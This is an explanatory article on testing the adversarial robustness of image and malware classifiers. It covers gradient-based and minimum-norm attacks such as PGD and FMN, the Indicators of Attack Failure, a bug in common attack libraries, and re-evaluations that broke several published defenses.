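# Battista Biggio on Testing Adversarial Robustness and Diagnosing Failed Attacks

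## Why do claims of robustness to adversarial examples so often fail?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Slides from 2023 by PRALab, a pattern-recognition laboratory at the University of Cagliari in Italy, show a typical case in which a model labels a photograph a school bus with 94% confidence but labels it an ostrich with 97% confidence after a small perturbation is added. Spammers and malware authors have strong incentives to look for such inputs. Researchers have proposed hundreds of defenses, many of which looked strong in the papers that introduced them but failed once others attacked them seriously.

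Battista Biggio and his collaborators argue that many defenses got good results because something went wrong in the attacks used to test them. Biggio, a full professor at Cagliari since 2024, says he was attacking spam filters and malware detectors well before adversarial examples were discovered. In 2013 he and seven co-authors published a general method for evading a trained classifier. Maura Pintor, also of Cagliari, led much of his later work on testing, and Fabio Roli, Wieland Brendel and Nicholas Carlini each co-authored at least one of the papers.

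### Budgets, norms and attacks

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. They started with an image of a 3 made up of 28 × 28 = 784 gray pixels, each with a value from 0 to 255. The attack could change the image by up to 5,000 gray levels in total, or about 6 per pixel on average, and it made these changes 10 levels at a time. The classifier took the altered digit for a 7, though to the eye it only weakly resembled one.

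The cap of 5,000 is a perturbation budget, usually written ε, and it has no meaning without a norm, which is a way of measuring the size of a change. If 100 of the 784 pixels are lightened by 10 levels each, the ℓ0 norm counts the altered values and gives 100. The ℓ1 norm adds up the alterations and gives 1,000 levels, or 3.9 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. On that same scale, the ℓ2 norm, or Euclidean length, gives 0.39, and the ℓ∞ norm, the largest single alteration, gives 10/255, or 0.04. A tester who allows 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, a common budget for small color photographs, would forbid this change but permit a shift of all 784 pixels by 8 levels each, which adds up to 6,272 levels and exceeds the 2013 cap of 5,000.

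A claim of robustness therefore applies to a particular norm and budget. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that real attackers need not keep to either. They defend the convention because it makes robustness measurable, and because a model fooled by small perturbations of this kind will almost certainly be fooled by more realistic ones.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack within the budget ε. A robustness curve plots this share against ε. It starts at the model's ordinary accuracy and falls as the budget grows.

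Random trials are a poor way to measure it. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure. Testers therefore search for errors, mostly with gradient-based attacks, which follow the slope of a loss function, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The best known of these, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a random point inside the budget and repeats one step many times. For the ℓ∞ norm the step is

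xᵢ₊₁ = Proj( xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, y)) )

where y is the correct label, L the loss and α the step size. The attack nudges every pixel in whichever direction raises the loss, and the projection Proj then pulls back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value.

PGD is a fixed-budget attack: the tester sets ε in advance and the attack looks for the most confident error within it. A minimum-norm attack turns the problem round and looks for the smallest change δ that makes the model err at all:

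minimize ‖δ‖ₚ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y

where f(x + δ) is the label that the model gives to the altered input and p names the norm.

### What a failed attack shows

A successful attack proves that the model is vulnerable on that input, because anyone can run the altered input through the model and see the error. A failed attack may mean that no adversarial example exists within the allowed perturbation, or that the search was poor.

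*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) expresses this point mathematically. Let d\*(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify x, and d(x) the size of the smallest such change that an attack has found. Then d(x) ≥ d\*(x), because no successful change can be smaller than the smallest one. True robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of inputs with d\*(x) > ε, but the tester can only count those with d(x) > ε, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one. If a model classifies 90 of 100 clean images correctly and an attack breaks 30 of those 90, the tester reports a robust accuracy of 60%. The true value may be anywhere from 0 to 60%, and a better attack can only lower the estimate.

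Only formal verification, a proof that no change within the budget alters the model's answer, gives a lower bound. Carlini and colleagues prefer such proofs where they are available, but in 2019 the proofs often required too much computation even for networks of modest size, unless the designers had built the network with verification in mind. The proofs also cover only the inputs checked. Most published claims of robustness therefore rest on the upper bound alone.

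A model can seem robust because an attack failed to find adversarial examples that exist. The 2013 paper already contains an instance. Besides the digits, Biggio and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDF files, which represented each file by its counts of about 100 keywords. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removal can corrupt the file. Against a linear detector, 5 to 10 additions were almost always enough. Neural networks seemed much more robust because their output hardly varied far from the decision boundary, so the gradient there was close to zero and the search stopped after a few steps. The researchers then added a term to the objective that drew the search towards regions full of legitimate files, and evasion succeeded far more often against the same networks, with the same limits on the attacker.

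Running more attacks does not necessarily help. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) observe in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* that every attack relies on assumptions about the shape of the loss, and that most existing attacks are small variations of one technique, so they tend to fail together. Carlini and colleagues warn that people who have put great effort into a defense easily take a failed attack as confirmation that the defense works, when very often the attack failed because they made a correctable error in applying it.

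### A history of broken defenses

Defensive distillation, a way of training networks, was reported to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that an unmodified attack failed only because distillation inflated the numbers entering the softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. After they scaled the numbers back down and made two other minor changes, the attack produced the misclassification they wanted on 96.4% of handwritten digits while changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Later that year, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, presented three new attacks that succeeded every time, with or without distillation.

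Other researchers had meanwhile tried to detect and reject adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, bypassed ten such methods, many of which failed even when the attacker knew nothing about the defense.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named the problem that had undermined distillation. Some defenses have missing, noisy or misleading gradients, so a standard attack fails to find adversarial examples that still exist. Athalye and his colleagues devised ways around three types of obfuscated gradients and circumvented seven of the nine defenses they examined from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference.

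The guidelines of 2019 grew out of these episodes. Carlini and colleagues asked the proponents of a defense to state exactly what the attacker wants, knows and may do, and to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. They called above all for adaptive attacks, which the tester designs around the particular defense. They also listed some inexpensive checks on the attack itself:

- A larger budget should raise the attack's success rate, and with a very large one the model should do no better than guessing.
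- Doubling the number of steps should not help the attack, since an attack that still improves had not finished.
- Attacks that do without gradients should succeed less often than those that use them. If they succeed more often, the defense is probably masking its gradients.

Carlini and colleagues did not offer the list as a certificate: a defense could pass every item and still be worthless.

Defenses kept failing even after adaptive attacks became a standard part of testing. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimate that the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. They then broke all 13 defenses they selected from leading conferences, although almost all of these had been tested with some adaptive attack. Most of the 13 added no robustness.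 The researchers who had proposed 12 of the defenses acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those who had proposed the other did not reply. The attacks required no new techniques. A common mistake in the original evaluations was to reuse an adaptive attack that had defeated an earlier defense without working out how to change it for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues partly blame earlier papers on breaking defenses, which typically showed the final, successful attack but not how it was developed.

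There is still no general solution. Adversarial training, which means training the model on adversarial examples, does withstand adaptive attacks. But according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), it scales poorly with model size, does not generalize from one kind of attack to another, and reduces accuracy on clean inputs.

### What Biggio and his co-authors ask of a test

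Biggio's general position, set out in *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018), is that security is an arms race in which designers usually react, and that they should act first instead. For example, when spammers moved their text into images, filter makers learned to read images, and the spammers then added noise. Acting first means modeling an attacker, simulating the attack and measuring the damage before deploying the system. In a worst-case test, the simulated attacker should know everything about the model, including its defense.

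Biggio and Roli therefore give very little weight to a model's survival against an attack built for some other target. Their example is a 2013 study by Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov, who reported that the most aggressive attack they could devise fooled a nonlinear PDF detector on only 0.025% of malicious files. They suspected that the nonlinearity protected the detector. Biggio and Roli judged that the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for nonlinear ones. Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient method from a 2013 paper they had co-written to show that nonlinear detectors were vulnerable too.

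Biggio and Roli also ask for attacks of increasing strength and for the whole robustness curve, because a single accuracy figure doesn't show how quickly accuracy falls as the attack budget grows. The classifier that is more accurate on clean data may lose accuracy faster than the other. The curve guarantees that performance will not drop by more than a stated amount within a given budget only if the attack has found the worst case at each budget. A gradient-based search may not find it, so Biggio and Roli overstate the result when they write that the curve ensures this limit.

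The later joint papers are more careful on this point. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn that if the testing tools are flawed, any guarantee or certificate based on them may be invalid. This is a practical concern now that the European Union's AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems. Scionis and colleagues (2026) write that high robust accuracy may reflect either a strong defense or a weak attack, and that standard testing cannot distinguish between the two.

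If failed attacks are the problem, testers need a way to notice them. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) argue this in *Indicators of Attack Failure* by analogy with software, where programmers have debuggers and automated tests as well as good advice. In slides on the project, Pintor and colleagues describe the existing remedies as manual and qualitative. They claim in the paper, whose conference version appeared in 2022, that researchers had mostly neglected the 2019 guidelines because they were hard to apply, and they cite as evidence the 13 broken defenses, which they date after the guidelines. This is overstated, since at least one of the 13 dates from 2018, and Tramèr and colleagues credit the guidelines and similar efforts with a noticeable improvement in practice. But the correction hardly weakens the case for debugging tools. If most researchers had ignored the advice, urging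 them to follow it might have been enough, whereas people who try to follow it and still make mistakes need something that shows them where. Tramèr and colleagues insist that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. The tools that Pintor and colleagues propose automate the detection of failed attacks and leave the work of adapting attacks largely to the tester.

The group has changed its mind about whether to test robustness with fixed-budget or minimum-norm attacks. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should change the input as little as possible, and recommend fixed-budget attacks for security testing. They reason that an attacker will use all the change the budget allows, and that a confident error is more likely to carry over in a transfer attack, where the attacker works on a substitute model and then tries the result on the real one. They add that minimal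 perturbations support guarantees only against an average level of change. Three years later, Biggio and Roli co-authored a paper with Pintor, Brendel and colleagues in which they prefer minimum-norm attacks because a single run yields robust accuracy at every budget.

The objection about averages no longer applies if the tester records the distance found for each input and counts how many exceed ε, instead of reporting the mean. The argument about transfer still holds for an attacker who must work from a substitute model, but it matters less to a tester who has the model itself. The accuracy of that tester's curve depends on how close the distances found are to the true minimum, because overestimating them can make the model look more robust than it is.

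## How does the Fast Minimum-Norm attack measure robustness?

For each input, the Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN), which Pintor and colleagues published in 2021, returns the size of the smallest change it found that fools the model. A tester can then calculate robust accuracy at any budget as the share of inputs whose distance exceeds that budget. Suppose FMN returns distances of 0.10, 0.20, 0.27, 0.40 and 0.90 for five images. Four of these exceed a budget of 0.15, so robust accuracy there is 80%. It is 40% at a budget of 0.30 and 20% at 0.50. The tester does not have to attack again for each budget, because a change of size 0.20 that fools the model also fits within every larger budget. A run of PGD at 0.30 would give only the 40% figure, and each other budget would require another run.

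Minimum-norm attacks existed before FMN, but they were slow, awkward to set up or limited to one norm.

### What earlier minimum-norm attacks cost

All these attacks minimize ‖δ‖ₚ subject to L(x + δ, y) < 0, and keep each pixel value between 0 and 1. The loss L is the difference between two of the scores, or logits, that the model assigns to the classes:

L(x, y) = f_y(x) − max f_j(x), taken over all classes j other than y

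If the model gives the correct class a score of 4.1 and the best wrong class 3.5, L is 0.6. L is negative only when some wrong class has the highest score, so the model misclassifies the input. PGD increases its loss, but L has the opposite sign, so this attack decreases it.

The CW attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, adds the condition to the objective as a penalty and minimizes ‖δ‖ₚ + c · max(L, 0). (Pintor and colleagues print min for max, evidently by mistake.) If the constant c is too small, the attack keeps the change small but never finds an error. If c is too large, the attack finds an error but does little to shrink the change. The right value differs from input to input, so CW has to search for it, restarting with each new value. Pintor and colleagues allowed it nine values, with up to 250 iterations for each.

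Two other attacks move along the decision boundary towards the original input. The Brendel & Bethge attack (BB) needs a starting point that the model already misclassifies, such as a photograph from another class. At each step it solves an optimization problem to find the best move within a small region. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) approximates the boundary by a flat surface and also solves a problem that takes a fair amount of computation at every step. It needs gradients for every output class, so it is slow for models with many classes.

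FMN is most similar to Decoupling Direction and Norm (DDN), which takes a PGD-like step within a budget and adjusts the budget as it goes. Each step takes little compute, but DDN works only for the ℓ2 norm. It rescales every change to a length of exactly ε, which hinders the search for a good direction under norms that favor sparse changes.

### Two alternating steps

FMN also minimizes the budget ε, looking for the smallest value at which some perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε fools the model. It alternates between updating ε and updating δ.

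The ε-step depends on how the search has gone so far:

- If FMN has not yet found an error, it sets εₖ = ‖δₖ₋₁‖ₚ + L/‖∇L‖_q.
- If the current input fools the model, it shrinks the budget to (1 − γₖ)εₖ₋₁, or to the size of the best change found so far if that is smaller.
- If the current input does not fool the model but an earlier one did, it raises the budget to (1 + γₖ)εₖ₋₁.

The formula for the first case estimates the distance to the boundary. The norm q is the dual of p, so q is ℓ1 when p is ℓ∞, ℓ∞ when p is ℓ1, and ℓ2 when p is ℓ2. The dual norm of the gradient is the fastest rate at which L can fall per unit of change in the p norm. Dividing L by that rate gives the distance at which L would reach zero if it kept falling at that rate.

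The rate γ starts at 0.05 or 0.3 in the 2021 experiments and falls to 0.0001 by cosine annealing, a schedule that follows half a cosine wave over the K steps of the run:

γₖ = γ_end + ½(γ_start − γ_end)(1 + cos(πk/K))

Large early changes in ε bring the search to the boundary, and smaller ones later damp its oscillation around it.

In the δ-step, FMN divides the gradient by its ℓ2 length, so that only its direction matters, and moves downhill by a step size α that also decays:

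δ ← δₖ₋₁ − αₖ · ∇L/‖∇L‖₂

As in PGD, FMN then projects the result onto the ε-ball, the set of changes no larger than ε. For ℓ2, it scales down the whole change if it is too large. For ℓ0, it keeps only the ε largest alterations, and for ℓ1 it uses a known projection algorithm. Finally, it clips any pixel value outside the valid range. FMN keeps track of the smallest successful change and returns that one, which may not be the last.

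As an invented example, suppose that moving an image a distance s in one fixed direction gives a loss of L(s) = 0.6 − 2s − s². The true boundary is where the loss reaches zero, at s = √1.6 − 1 ≈ 0.265. To keep the arithmetic simple, γ stays at 0.05 and each δ-step reaches the edge of the ball. At the start, L is 0.6 and its slope has size 2, so the first estimate is 0.6/2 = 0.300. This is slightly too far because the loss falls faster than a straight line would.

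| Step | Calculation of ε | ε | L(ε) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0.6/2 | 0.300 | −0.090 | success |
| 2 | 0.300 × 0.95 | 0.285 | −0.051 | success |
| 3 | 0.285 × 0.95 | 0.271 | −0.015 | success |
| 4 | 0.271 × 0.95 | 0.257 | +0.019 | miss |
| 5 | 0.257 × 1.05 | 0.270 | −0.013 | success |

If the run stopped here, it would return 0.270, about 2% more than the true distance, and a tester using a perturbation limit of 0.267 would wrongly count the image as robust. With γ fixed, further progress is slow because a shrinking step followed by a growing one multiplies ε by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975. If γ had fallen to 0.01, one shrinking step from 0.270 would reach 0.267, and the perturbed image would still fool the model.

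A real image has thousands of dimensions, so FMN has to find the direction as well as the distance. As it crosses back and forth over the boundary, it also moves along it, until it reaches a point where no small sideways move brings it closer to the original. That point is a local optimum, and there may be a nearer boundary point elsewhere.

The alternation resembles DDN's, but FMN pulls a change back only when it exceeds ε and allows smaller changes. This is the main reason FMN works for all four norms. Scionis and colleagues later used FMN's rule for shrinking and growing the budget to build a minimum-norm version of another attack.

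### The experiments of 2021

Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with the four other attacks on seven models, using 1,000 test images from each of two datasets. Four models classified handwritten digits from MNIST, and three classified small color photographs from CIFAR-10. Each attack had at least 1,000 queries per run, counting only forward passes. FMN also makes a backward pass at each step, so its runs would be about 2,000 queries under the convention of later benchmarks, which counts both kinds of pass.

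The main measure was the median distance, the perturbation size at which the model misclassifies half the images. The table gives some results for attacks that succeed if the model predicts any wrong label.

| Model and norm | FMN | BB | FAB | DDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 model C1, ℓ1 | 3.04 | 3.75 | 4.79 | – |
| CIFAR-10 model C1, ℓ2 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-10 model C1, ℓ∞ | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.033 | – |
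| MNIST model M4, ℓ2 | 0.94 | 1.61 | 2.97 | 0.79 |
| MNIST model M2, ℓ∞ | 0.339 | 0.330 | 0.337 | – |

FMN's clearest advantage was under ℓ1. On C1, an adversarially trained network, it came within 10% of its final value after 48 queries, compared with 674 for BB and 124 for FAB. This measure compares each attack with its own final value, so an attack that settles early on a poor answer would do well, but FMN also found the smallest distance. Each FMN query took 27 milliseconds, compared with 33 for BB and 84 for FAB.

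To get these distances, Pintor and colleagues ran each attack 10 to 16 times per image, with different settings or starting points, and kept the best result. FMN had 12 runs, which combined two values of γ, three step sizes and two kinds of starting point. When they chose a single setting for all the images, FMN's median on C1 under ℓ1 rose to 4.28, while BB's rose to 7.02. This supports their claim that FMN depends less on careful tuning than its rivals do. The single-setting comparison is also more useful to a tester who can't run each attack a dozen times.

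They also compared FMN with PGD on two pretrained networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, choosing the settings on 20 images and testing on 1,000 others. At an ℓ1 budget of 1.0, FMN fooled ResNet18 on 38.4% of images and VGG16 on 39.8%, against 31.4% and 30.4% for PGD. Under ℓ2, FMN led by four to five percentage points. Under ℓ∞, it led by 55.2% to 51.0% on ResNet18 and tied at 49.0% on VGG16. So a minimum-norm attack can cover every budget without being weaker at a particular one. But the ℓ∞ budget was only 0.0004, about a tenth of one gray level, and models that fail half the time under so small a change are a poor test of how the attacks would fare against a serious defense.

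FMN did worse than other attacks on some of the defended models. DDN found smaller changes on M4, which was trained with formal verification in mind, and BB found smaller ones on the adversarially trained M2. Pintor and colleagues describe FMN as only slightly worse in such cases. That is fair for M2, where FMN's median was 3% larger than BB's, but on M4 it was 19% larger than DDN's, and 36% larger when each attack used one setting for all images. FMN was also slow on these two models under ℓ1, taking 363 queries on M2 and 631 on M4 to come within 10% of its final value.

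The suggested explanation is that these models have noisy gradients and flat regions around the clean inputs, which hinder FMN's first steps. Where the gradient is close to zero, the initial estimate divides L by a tiny number, which can put the boundary much too far away. Normalizing the gradient still gives a step of full length, but noise may determine its direction.

Pintor and colleagues acknowledge that FMN's main limitation is its performance under ℓ2 and ℓ∞, where it only rivals other attacks, especially against robust models that may have obfuscated gradients. Under ℓ0 and ℓ1, it consistently beats them. To improve FMN, they suggest averaging the gradient over randomly perturbed copies of the input, or adding momentum and restarts. They also expect FMN to be as easy as PGD to adapt to new defenses, since its core is a PGD step, but their 2021 experiments did not test this.

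### Tuning the attack to the model

Mura, Floris and colleagues, including Pintor and Biggio, worked on the weakness under ℓ∞ in *HO-FMN* (2025). They made three parts of the δ-step interchangeable: the loss, the optimizer that turns gradients into updates, and the step-size schedule. The ε-step still shrinks and grows the budget as before, but HO-FMN drops the initial estimate of the distance and leaves the search unconstrained until it first succeeds. In preliminary tests, the estimate had sped up the early steps without much changing the final result.

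HO-FMN also replaces the ℓ2-normalized gradient with the steepest step in the chosen norm. For ℓ∞, that step is the sign of the gradient, as in PGD.

The attack can use any of three losses. The first is the original logit difference, and the second is cross-entropy, the usual training loss. The third, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), divides the logit difference by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If a model multiplies all its scores by 100, the logit difference also grows a hundredfold but DLR stays the same, which makes it easier to find a step size that suits different models. Combining these losses with three optimizers, only one of which needs a separate schedule, gives 12 possible configurations.

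HO-FMN uses Bayesian optimization to search for good settings for each configuration. It makes eight trial runs with settings spread over the allowed range, fits a statistical model that predicts the median distance from the settings, and uses the predictions and their uncertainty to choose 24 more trials. The tester then attacks with the configurations that gave the smallest median distances. DLR was usually the best loss, and on six of nine CIFAR-10 models the best configuration combined it with plain gradient descent and cosine annealing. That combination is close to the original FMN with a different loss.

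Mura and colleagues tested the result on 12 robust models, nine for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 and three for ImageNet at 4/255. They compared it with untuned FMN and with two versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Untuned FMN overestimated the robustness of all 12 models, giving a robust accuracy 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher than the better APGD version did.

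Tuning moved FMN ahead of APGD on ten of the 12 models. On a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 63.5% with untuned FMN, 59.6% with tuned FMN and 61.0% with APGD. The other gains over APGD were smaller, in one case a single image out of 1,000. APGD stayed ahead by 0.2 points on two CIFAR-10 models.

The comparison favors HO-FMN in two ways. On CIFAR-10, HO-FMN had three configurations per model, while APGD had two versions. Keeping the lowest robust accuracy across configurations is legitimate, but the configuration that tuning had ranked first beat APGD on only four of the nine models, tied on one and lost on four. The untuned baseline may also have been weaker than necessary, because it used an initial step size of 1. Pintor and colleagues had tried 10, 100 and 1,000 for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ because normalized steps are small in that norm. Some of the improvement may therefore come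 from correcting a poor default.

The speed advantage also depends on whether tuning time is counted. Mura and colleagues got distances from APGD by running it five times in a binary search over budgets, which took 18 to 20 seconds for a batch of 128 images and gave a median distance of 0.054. The tuned attack took about 5 seconds and gave 0.053, but tuning one configuration took about 263 seconds. At 13 to 15 seconds saved per batch, the attack makes up its tuning time only after roughly 2,400 images. Trying all 12 configurations would take most of an hour.

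The best settings vary by model, so the tester has to repeat the tuning for each new one. Because the search minimizes the median, it favors settings that work well near the budget at which the attack succeeds on half the images, and these may not be the best for the rest of the curve. Mura and colleagues tested HO-FMN only under ℓ∞ and left the other three norms to future work.

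## How do the Indicators of Attack Failure detect a flawed evaluation?

The overestimates from untuned FMN were discovered only because better attacks were available for comparison. A tester usually has no better attack, so in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor and colleagues examine the attack itself. They take six measurements, mostly from the points the attack visited and the loss at each, and pair each measurement with a failure and a remedy.

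### Six failures

A gradient-based attack can go wrong at any stage, including in the loss it optimizes or in the choice of a substitute model when the real one has no usable gradients.

| Failure | Indicator | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients: part of the model has no usable derivative | Unavailable gradients: the gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) |
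| Stochastic gradients: randomness or noise makes the gradient uninformative | Unstable predictions: the loss varies sharply between close neighbors | Expectation over transformation (EoT) |
| Implementation errors: the attack discards a success | Silent success: the last point fails, but an earlier one fooled the model | Return the best point found |
| Non-converging attack: the search stops too early or takes steps of the wrong size | Incomplete optimization: the loss is still falling at the end | Change the step size or the number of steps |
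| Non-adaptive attack: the attack ignores part of the defense | Transfer failure: the result fools the substitute but not the real model | Build the whole defense into the attack |
| Unreachable misclassification: the search gets stuck where there are no adversarial examples | Unconstrained attack failure: the attack fails even with no limit on the change | Change the loss |

BPDA keeps the model's predictions the same and changes only how the gradient is calculated. It replaces the derivative of the troublesome component with that of the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel to one of a few gray levels. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient through it is zero. But the rounded image looks much like the original, so computing the gradient as if the rounding were absent still gives the attack a useful direction.

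To handle randomness, EoT averages the loss over many draws of the model's random transformations, or over many randomly perturbed copies of the input, and the attack follows the gradient of that average.

Pintor and colleagues say they were the first to identify two of the failures, implementation errors and unreachable misclassification. Earlier papers had described the other four without giving an automatic way to detect them. Unreachable misclassification is only partly new, because the 2019 guidelines already included the advice to try a very large budget and be suspicious if the attack still failed. Pintor and colleagues added the diagnosis that the search has settled in a bad local minimum, often a flat region.

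### The two thresholds

Four of the indicators give a plain yes or no for each input. Unstable predictions and incomplete optimization need a threshold.

To measure unstable predictions, the tester draws s neighbors of the input x at random from a ball of ℓ2 radius r and computes the average relative change in the loss, capped at 1:

V(x) = min( (1/s) · Σ |(L₀ − Lᵢ)/L₀|, 1 )

L₀ is the loss at x, and L₁ to L_s are the losses at the neighbors. Pintor and colleagues use 100 neighbors and a radius of 0.001, and the indicator fires if V is at least 0.1. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, so a change of that length moves each one by less than a hundredth of a gray level on average. Such a small change barely affects the loss of an ordinary model. V averaged 0.41 and 1.00 on the two defenses with noisy gradients, and no more than about 0.03 on the other models. Any threshold from 0.1 to 0.3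 would have separated the two groups, and the researchers chose the low end because they consider a missed failure much worse than a false alarm. However, they set the thresholds on the same models they used to demonstrate the indicators, so the clean separation is not independent evidence.

Incomplete optimization is the share of the total loss reduction that came in the last k of n steps:

D(x) = |L̂ₙ − L̂ₙ₋ₖ| / (max L̂ᵢ − min L̂ᵢ)

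In this formulation the attack tries to lower the loss, and L̂ᵢ is the lowest loss it has reached by step i. Here k is 10 and the indicator fires if D is at least 1%.

In an invented example, an attack lowers the loss from 8.0 at the start to 2.0 after 40 steps and 1.4 after 50. D is (2.0 − 1.4)/(8.0 − 1.4) = 0.6/6.6, or 9.1%, so the indicator fires. When the tester doubles the number of steps, the lowest loss is 0.52 after 90 steps and 0.50 after 100. D falls to 0.02/7.5, or 0.27%, and the indicator does not fire.

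Under this formula, an attack of only ten steps scores 100% if it makes any progress, because its last ten steps are the whole run. An attack that never makes progress does not trigger the indicator, because a search stuck from the start looks the same as one that has finished. The unconstrained attack is meant to catch that case.

### The order of the checks

Pintor and colleagues recommend the following order, which avoids spending computation on an attack that can't work:

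1. Check a small random sample of inputs, ten in their experiments, for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions. A single positive is enough to apply BPDA or EoT, because either failure would make the attack useless on the rest.
2. Run the attack on all the inputs.
3. Check for silent success, incomplete optimization and transfer failure. Apply the remedies and repeat the attack on the affected inputs.
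4. If none of these indicators fires but the attack still fails, remove the limit on the change and try again on a small sample. If the attack fails on even one input, change the loss.

An attack with no limit on the size of its perturbation could turn a photograph of a cat into one of a dog, so an adversarial example certainly exists. If the attack doesn't find one, its search must have failed.

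Pintor and colleagues call their protocol semi-automated. A wrapper around the attack can keep the best point automatically, but changing the loss or building the whole defense into the attack requires someone who understands the defense.

### The bug in four attack libraries

The four most widely used Python libraries for adversarial examples, Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, all contained the same error when Pintor and colleagues examined them. Their PGD code returned the last point it reached, even if only an earlier point had fooled the model. If an image fooled the model at step 17 but not at step 20, the last step, the attack counted as a failure and the image as robust.

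This matters most when the loss is noisy and the attack keeps crossing the decision boundary. In the original test of k-winners-take-all, a defense with a very noisy loss, the attack found and then discarded a successful adversarial example on 23 of 100 images. In an earlier run that Pintor (2021) presented, fixing the implementation cut that defense's robust accuracy from 58% to 36% before any other repair. On a defense that randomly transforms its inputs, the attack discarded successful examples on 33 images, about as many as the original test counted as robust. Some of those successes may have been due to chance, because that model can classify the same image differently each time.

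AutoAttack had a related fault. It returned the original image whenever it found no adversarial example. This spoils transfer tests, because a point that fails to fool the substitute model may still fool the target.

Torchattacks still has the bug. The PGD code in its current documentation overwrites the perturbed images at each step and returns those from the last step. Foolbox probably has the bug too. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Foolbox Native* shows only one release since 3.3.3, the version with the bug, and the release notes reproduced by Safety CLI list an EoT wrapper and a new attack but no change to PGD.

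It is unclear whether ART and CleverHans still have the error. Pintor and colleagues found it in ART 1.11.0. NewReleases' *github Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.20.0* lists no fixes in that version, but a release in between could have contained one. The older TensorFlow code published by CleverHans passes only the current point from one step to the next, but this doesn't show what its newer code does. A tester can avoid the error in any of the libraries by checking the model's output at every step. Cinà and colleagues later counted unverified implementations among the main reasons robustness tests are unreliable.

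### Seven defenses tested again

Pintor and colleagues repeated the original evaluations of seven published defenses on 100 test images each, then applied the remedies that the indicators pointed to. They also ran two unadapted versions of APGD, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with DLR. The APGD column gives the lower result of the two.

| Defense | Original | Repaired | APGD | Indicators that fired on the original test |
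|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 1% | 0% | unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 9% | 28% | unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimization, unconstrained failure |
| Input transformations | 32% | 0% | 12% | unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimization |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | incomplete optimization, unconstrained failure |
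| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 77% | 1% | 3% | incomplete optimization, transfer failure, unconstrained failure |
| JPEG compression | 85% direct, 74% transfer | 1% | 51% | unavailable gradients (direct), transfer failure (transfer) |
| Deep Neural Rejection | 75% | 3% | 2% | incomplete optimization, unconstrained failure |

The paper is inconsistent about two of these cases, so the figures here follow its results table. The JPEG defense has two starting points because the researchers first attacked it directly and then transferred an attack from a model without the compression step. Their discussion describes the ensemble diversity test as a transfer failure, evidently by mistake. The test used a direct attack with only ten steps, so the incomplete optimization indicator fired on every image.

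The JPEG case is also relevant to the choice between fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks. The original transfer attack, DeepFool, is a minimum-norm attack that stops as soon as it crosses the boundary, and its results rarely fooled the real model. The corrected attack used BPDA to approximate the gradient of the compression step and PGD to seek a confident error, which Biggio and Roli had recommended for transfer attacks.

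A k-winners-take-all network keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer. A tiny change in the input can alter which outputs survive, so the loss changes abruptly and its slope at any one point is a poor guide to where adversarial examples lie. The indicator for unstable predictions fired on all ten images checked. Pintor and colleagues averaged the loss over 2,000 noisy copies of the input, kept the best point and ran more steps, which brought robust accuracy down from 67% to 9%. The indicator for incomplete optimization still fired on 6% of the images and the unconstrained attack still failed on two out of ten, so even 9% may be too high. Both versions of APGD did worse because neither averages out the noise. *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a tutorial for the Cagliari group's SecML-Torch library, likewise explains that plain PGD hardly improves its objective on such a model and that Expectation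 over Transformation (EoT) fixes the problem.

Deep Neural Rejection is a defense by Biggio's group that nobody had broken before. It adds a rejection class to a trained network, using support vector machines on the network's inner layers to reject inputs unlike the training data. The original test used PGD without normalizing the gradient, so the steps were small wherever the gradient was small, and the incomplete optimization indicator fired on every image. The search also sometimes got stuck in the rejection class, where the attack fails because the model has flagged the input. Using more steps and a loss that steers away from rejection reduced robust accuracy from 75% to 3%.

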